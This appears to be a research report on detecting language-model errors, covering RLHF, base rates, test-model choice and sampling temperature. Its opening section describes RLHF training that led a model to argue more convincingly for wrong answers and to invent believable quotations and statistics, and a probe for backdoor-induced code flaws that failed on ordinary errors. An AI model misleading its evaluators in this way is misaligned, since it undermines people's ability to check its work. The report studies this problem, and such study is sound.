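Fine-tuning can also make errors harder for people to detect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the second model rates highly. If raters sometimes approve of convincing but wrong answers, this training can reward the first model for being convincing even when it is wrong.

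*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. A version of Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between one right and one wrong option and arguing for its choice. The researchers then trained the model with RLHF in two ways, one using ratings of answers and arguments for this task, and the other using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies.

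Thirty-five experienced readers, hired for the study, saw the passage, the question and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They did not know whether the argument came from the model before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice. The wrong answers in the last two columns come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

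| Ratings used in RLHF | Readers' errors, before | Readers' errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for an accepted wrong answer, which this report calls a miss. The miss rate rose by about 24 points in both cases, while the model's accuracy barely improved. The rise was widespread, with 71% of readers making more errors after the model's task-specific training and 76% after its general training. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions.

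The readers could simply have become more trusting of everything the model wrote, in which case they would have accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, the rise in approval equals the change in wrong answers accepted plus the change in right answers accepted, both measured as shares of all answers. The rise in readers' errors equals the first change minus the second. After the task-specific training, approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, so wrong answers accepted rose by 10.8 points and right answers accepted fell by 4.8. After the general training, approval rose by 9.4 points and errors by 7.4, so wrong answers accepted rose by 8.4 points and right answers accepted by only 1.0.

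Readers therefore gave almost all of their extra trust to wrong answers, and they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is stronger evidence than Chen and Shu's experiment with rewritten news, which included no true stories and used ChatGPT as the only machine writer.

Changes in the model's arguments may explain this. Before RLHF, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the effect seems to come from the human ratings and not from reinforcement learning in general.

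Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming, where the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They also tested a probe that, in earlier work, had almost perfectly detected the flaws that researchers had trained a model to put in its programs in response to a trigger (AUROC 0.993). On errors from the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. A detector's success on errors that researchers induced can therefore be very weak evidence that it will detect errors that arise from ordinary training.

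The experiment holds the readers and questions constant and changes only one part of a model's training, so it is good evidence about RLHF but not about newer models as a whole. A newer model may also have more knowledge, better reasoning or training that rewards correct answers. The experiment used only one small model for questions and another for programs.

### When errors become rarer

When models make fewer errors, a detector's flags are more likely to be wrong, even if each error is as easy to detect as before. This happened with the real peer reviews. For example, a detector might check 1,000 texts, catching 80% of the false ones and accepting 80% of the true ones.

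| Share of texts that are false | False texts flagged | True texts flagged | Flags that are correct | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 100 |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% | 40 |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% | 2 |

The detector is the same in every row, but when one text in 20 is false, five in six of the texts it flags are true. To keep 80% of its flags correct at that rate, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 1% while still catching 80% of the false texts.

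Rarer errors still help someone who reads only the texts that the detector accepts. The share of accepted texts that contain an error falls from 20% when half of all texts are false to 1.3% when one in 20 is false.

Measures such as F1 also fall when errors become rarer, which can look like a loss of detection skill. The probe by Rathmayr and colleagues had an F1 of 0.763 on all the RAGTruth responses, 34.9% of which contained hallucinations. Its F1 was 0.40 on responses from the two generators that erred in about 10% of their responses.

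Most of this drop in F1 can come from false responses being rarer, even if they are no harder to detect. If the probe caught 80% of the false responses overall, an F1 of 0.763 implies a false alarm rate of about 16%. If those rates stayed the same but only 10% of responses were false, F1 would be about 0.50. The remaining drop of 0.10 could mean that the better generators' errors were harder to detect, or that the probe needed a different threshold for them.

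### Which models test builders choose

Rare errors also take a lot of work to collect. If a model errs in 2% of its answers, researchers must check about 12,500 answers to find 250 errors. At an error rate of 25%, they need to check only 1,000. Test builders therefore have a good reason to choose weaker models, or questions that strong models still get wrong.

In *AutoHall*, Cao and colleagues asked models to write supporting references for claims from three fact-checking datasets. They counted a reference as hallucinated if it led to the wrong verdict on the claim. Their main detection test used ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, which they say they chose for their higher rates of hallucination. They left out GPT-4o, which had a lower rate than ChatGPT on all three datasets. They also left out Llama-3-8B, although it had a higher rate than either Llama 2 model. Its higher rate shows that a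 newer release does not always make fewer errors.

They later added DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model. It hallucinated in only 1.5% to 2.8% of its references on two of the datasets, and they tested detection on the third, WICE, where the rate was 31% to 34%. Their detector prompts a model for several references to the same claim and checks them for contradictions. It classified 65–68% of DeepSeek-R1's references correctly, compared with 63–65% of ChatGPT's, so the newer model's errors were apparently no harder to detect. But each model checked its own text, so the detector changed along with the generator.

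This result is harder to interpret because the labels in WICE record whether a cited web page supports a claim from Wikipedia, not whether the claim is true. Some of DeepSeek-R1's recorded errors may therefore not be errors. About 26% of the claims that Cao and colleagues used are labeled "not supported", so a model that endorsed every claim would have a hallucination rate of about 26%, even if many of the unsupported claims were true.

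Other researchers faced the same shortage of errors, including those who left two strong models out of *OptArgus*. Hu, Tong and colleagues found that six of the eight combinations of recent model and reasoning setting made no errors on 2,925 questions when the prompt included both scientists' profiles. Ding and colleagues included summaries by GPT-5, but only of FaithBench's hard-to-judge articles. Strong models' errors in test sets therefore often come from unusually difficult material, so detection scores on them may not apply to the errors the same models make in everyday use.

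## How sampling temperature affects detection

Researchers who need more errors from a model can raise its sampling temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. This may also change how easy the errors are to detect. But "temperature" can refer to three different settings in the same experiment:

- the generator's temperature when it writes the text being judged
- the temperature at which a consistency detector, such as semantic entropy, draws extra answers for comparison
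- the judge model's temperature when it writes its verdict.

Researchers can set the temperature for writing a text separately from the temperature for checking it. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT wrote the false texts at a temperature of 1.0 and judged them at 0. A detector could also check a reply that the chatbot wrote at 0.2 by drawing ten extra answers at 1.0.

### From scores to probabilities

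Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If candidate i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Dividing the candidate tokens' scores by a temperature T below 1 widens the gaps between them, so the top candidate is sampled more often. As T approaches 0, its probability approaches 1. Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The top answer has a probability of about 67% at T = 1 and about 87% at T = 0.5.

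| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 61% |

The last column is 1 minus the probability that both samples give the same answer. At a temperature of 1, that is 1 − (0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09²), or about 0.49.

True answers also vary more at a higher temperature, so more disagreement does not by itself help a consistency detector. Suppose the model gets this question wrong and another question right, and the scores for the other question are 4, 1 and 0. The detector draws two samples for each question and flags the answer if the samples differ. Its AUROC is again the average of the share of false answers it flags and the share of true answers it accepts.

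| Temperature | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 1% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 49% | 12% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 61% | 42% | 0.60 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 increases the AUROC because disagreement grows more on the false answer than on the true one. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the AUROC because disagreement then grows more on the true answer. If the false answer also had scores of 4, 1 and 0, the AUROC would be 0.5 at every temperature, because the model would assign the same probability to both answers.

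### The temperature of the text being judged

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) varied the generator's temperature. Their detector is a probe that reads a model's attention maps. As a model processes each token, it assigns weights that determine how much it draws on that token and each earlier one. An attention map is the table of these weights, and a model produces hundreds of them, one for each "head" in each layer.

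For each token in an attention map, the method averages the weights that the token receives from itself and all later tokens, then subtracts the weight it gives itself. If a token gives itself 0.1 and two later tokens each give it 0.4, the average is 0.3 and the result is 0.2. A high value marks a token that later tokens weight heavily. The method is called LapEigvals because these values are the eigenvalues of a matrix known as the graph Laplacian. It keeps the largest values from each map, compresses them to 512 numbers and feeds them to a simple classifier trained on labelled answers.

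Binkowski and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer TriviaQA questions at several temperatures and used GPT-4o mini to label the answers right or wrong. Higher temperatures usually produce more wrong answers, which would have changed the mix of training examples. They therefore drew 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers at each temperature, repeated the draw ten times and trained probes on each sample. LapEigvals and two other attention-map probes did better at higher temperatures.

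Balancing the sample equalises the number of errors, but the kinds of error can still differ. If the right answer has a score of 2 and two wrong answers have scores of 1 and 0, the model will pick a wrong answer 13% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 33% of the time at 1. Raising the temperature therefore adds errors on questions where the model favoured the right answer. These errors may be easier for a probe to detect, because the chosen word conflicts with what the model favoured. Binkowski and colleagues also suggest that errors at high temperatures may be of a different kind, but they did not test this. One test would be to compare only questions that the model gets wrong at every temperature.

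A broader comparison gave less regular results. The researchers had the models answer six question sets at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, this time without balancing right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC of LapEigvals for two of the models. The HaluEval row uses only that test set's questions, so the models made the errors themselves. CoQA consists of conversational questions about a passage.

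| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.1 | Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0 | Llama-3.2-3B, 0.1 | Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.812 |
| HaluEval | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.828 |
| NQ-Open | 0.793 | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.693 |
| SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.757 |
| TriviaQA | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.743 | 0.787 |

The higher temperature was better in nine of these 12 comparisons, though Binkowski and colleagues describe it as consistently better. The largest change, on NQ-Open with the smaller model, was a drop of 0.086. Each figure comes from a single training run, and many of the differences are under 0.02. The balanced sweep is better evidence, but it covers one model and one set of questions.

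Even if errors are easier to detect at a high temperature, raising the temperature for that reason may not be worthwhile. Suppose a higher setting increases the number of wrong answers from 30 to 40 in every 100, and the share that a detector catches from 80% to 82%. The detector would then miss about seven errors in every 100 answers instead of six.

### The temperature of the extra samples

In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY drew ten answers to each question for their detectors to compare, and tested sampling temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. Some of their detectors measure only how much the answers differ in meaning, while others use the probabilities of the tokens. A method they call Stacked combines both in a classifier trained on labelled examples.

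Higher temperatures generally produced more varied answers, but AUROC did not consistently improve. The researchers highlight two datasets on which Stacked's AUROC, averaged over its three versions, showed opposite results. On HotpotQA, it was 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.706 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it peaked at 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 and fell to 0.461, slightly below chance, at 1.2.

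On HotpotQA, the share of questions for which all ten answers had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, which gave the detector more disagreement to use. On AmbigQA, disagreement is less informative because many questions have several correct answers. For example, the accepted answers to a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction. A model that has learned all of these may give a different one each time without making an error.

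The gain on HotpotQA may be due to chance. Each dataset had only about 200 questions, and a second set of answers from GPT-4.1-mini at the default temperature of 1.0 changed the average Stacked score on HotpotQA from 0.60 to 0.66, nearly as much as the 0.07 difference between temperatures. On AmbigQA, the second set changed the score by 0.09, much less than the 0.24 drop in the temperature sweep, so that drop is more likely to be real.

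Pawar and colleagues do not say whether they kept the judged answers the same throughout the sweep. If they generated new ones at each temperature, the errors changed along with the samples. Temperature mattered less in the fine-tuning study by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, where the original model's semantic entropy score varied by only 0.01 between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0.

#### Summaries that all look alike

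One of the BNY datasets contains summaries of invented financial texts that were written to include similar company names and nearly equal figures. At the default temperature, in 99% of the cases with a hallucination, the ten summaries of a text counted as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy was therefore almost always 0, and its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.50 for all four generators.

The method of comparison may be partly responsible. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning. Two summaries that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings, so they can end up in the same group even though they contradict each other. A higher temperature would not help if it changed only details that the comparison overlooks. Comparing the summaries claim by claim might reveal more disagreement, but the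 researchers did not try this.

#### Confident errors at two temperatures

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models make with high certainty on questions they can answer correctly. They asked each question six times, once with the model picking the most likely word at each step and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and counted the model as knowing the fact if all six answers were correct. They then changed the wording around the question and checked whether the model still got it right. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

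Across three models, two question sets and four styles of prompt, such errors occurred on 4% to 14% of the questions that a model had answered correctly six times. The researchers measured the model's certainty in several ways, including semantic entropy over samples drawn at a temperature of 1. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. By this measure, 11% of Mistral-7B's errors on TriviaQA counted as certain, and 20% on Natural Questions, the collection behind NQ-Open. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the figures were 23% and 31%.

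Simhi and colleagues report similar results with samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures should make errors repeat more often. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, all ten samples would give the first answer 2% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 24% of the time at 0.5. But true answers also repeat more often, and a threshold chosen to separate them from errors can shift to compensate. The share of errors labelled "certain" therefore need not rise, even if more errors are repeated word for word.

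The result at temperature 1 matters more because it shows that confident errors also occur when a low temperature isn't suppressing the alternatives. Like the repeated errors that Darshan and colleagues studied, these errors are a problem for any detector that relies on disagreement. In *HACK*, methods that withheld an answer when the model was uncertain worked well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. A probe of the model's hidden states performed more evenly.

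The same temperature can also produce very different amounts of variation in two models. About a fifth of the ordinary Mistral model's errors began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors began with a token at 0.9 or higher. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1, two samples differ 18% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 2% at 0.5. A temperature that works well for one model may therefore produce too little disagreement between samples from another.

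### The temperature of the judge

A judge model's temperature changes neither the text nor the evidence, only how randomly the model turns its scores into a verdict. Suppose a judge always gives one verdict a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and that it favours the right verdict on 80% of texts. At a temperature of 0, it always states the verdict it favours and is 80% accurate. At 1, it is right on

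0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of texts. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, and its accuracy is about 71%. In this example the judge is equally sure of every verdict, so randomness can only lower its expected accuracy. If a judge is much less sure of its wrong verdicts than of its right ones, randomness can raise its accuracy by reversing more wrong verdicts than right ones. The effect is even less predictable if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because different samples may then follow different arguments.

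Among these studies, only *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* varied the judge's temperature. It introduces a way of choosing worked examples for the judge's prompt and compares it with two existing methods. Using answers and dialogue replies from HaluEval, the researchers raised the temperature of two small judges, Qwen3-4B and Falcon3-3B, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both judges' accuracy varied less across temperatures with examples chosen with the new method than with examples chosen with the other two.

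Stability means little for Falcon3-3B, because its accuracy at a temperature of 0 was only 51% on both tasks, so close to chance that added randomness could hardly lower it. The result is more informative for Qwen3-4B, which scored 70.5% on answers and 72.0% on dialogue. Good examples may have widened the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no", so random sampling changed fewer verdicts. But this sweep can't show whether a higher temperature makes false text easier or harder to detect, because the texts stayed the same.

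### Whether the results conflict

The attention-map probes improved at higher temperatures and the BNY detectors did not improve consistently, but these results are compatible because the two studies varied the temperature of different text. Binkowski and colleagues varied the temperature used to generate the answers that their probes judged, and the probes need only one run of the model. Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature used to generate the extra samples that served as evidence, which helps only if those samples vary more for false answers than for true ones. The confident errors described in *HACK* are one reason why more randomness in the extra samples may not help.

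Separating the effects of the first two temperatures would take a crossed design. For example, a model could write answers at 0.2 and at 1.0, and the detector could check each set with extra samples drawn at both temperatures. None of these studies used such a design.

Most of the evidence also comes from short answers. Binkowski and colleagues told their models to answer as briefly as possible, and Simhi and colleagues limited answers to five tokens when they tested what a model knew. The two opposite results that Pawar and colleagues describe also come from question answering. Only the judge sweep included dialogue replies, and it did not vary how they were written.

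Temperature could affect detection differently in longer texts because it applies to every token. If each of five tokens had the probabilities in the first example, two samples would match word for word 26% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 3% of the time at 1. Nearly all samples of a 60-word summary would differ somewhere, mostly in wording that doesn't affect the facts. A consistency detector would have to flag a changed date without also flagging those differences in wording.

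None of the four studies tested human readers. Of the three temperatures, only the one used to generate the text can affect a reader who sees just the finished text. A high setting might make errors easier to notice by producing odd wording, or harder to notice by replacing a correct name with a plausible wrong one. An experiment could test this by showing people true and false answers to the same questions, generated at several temperatures, and comparing how often they flag each kind as false.
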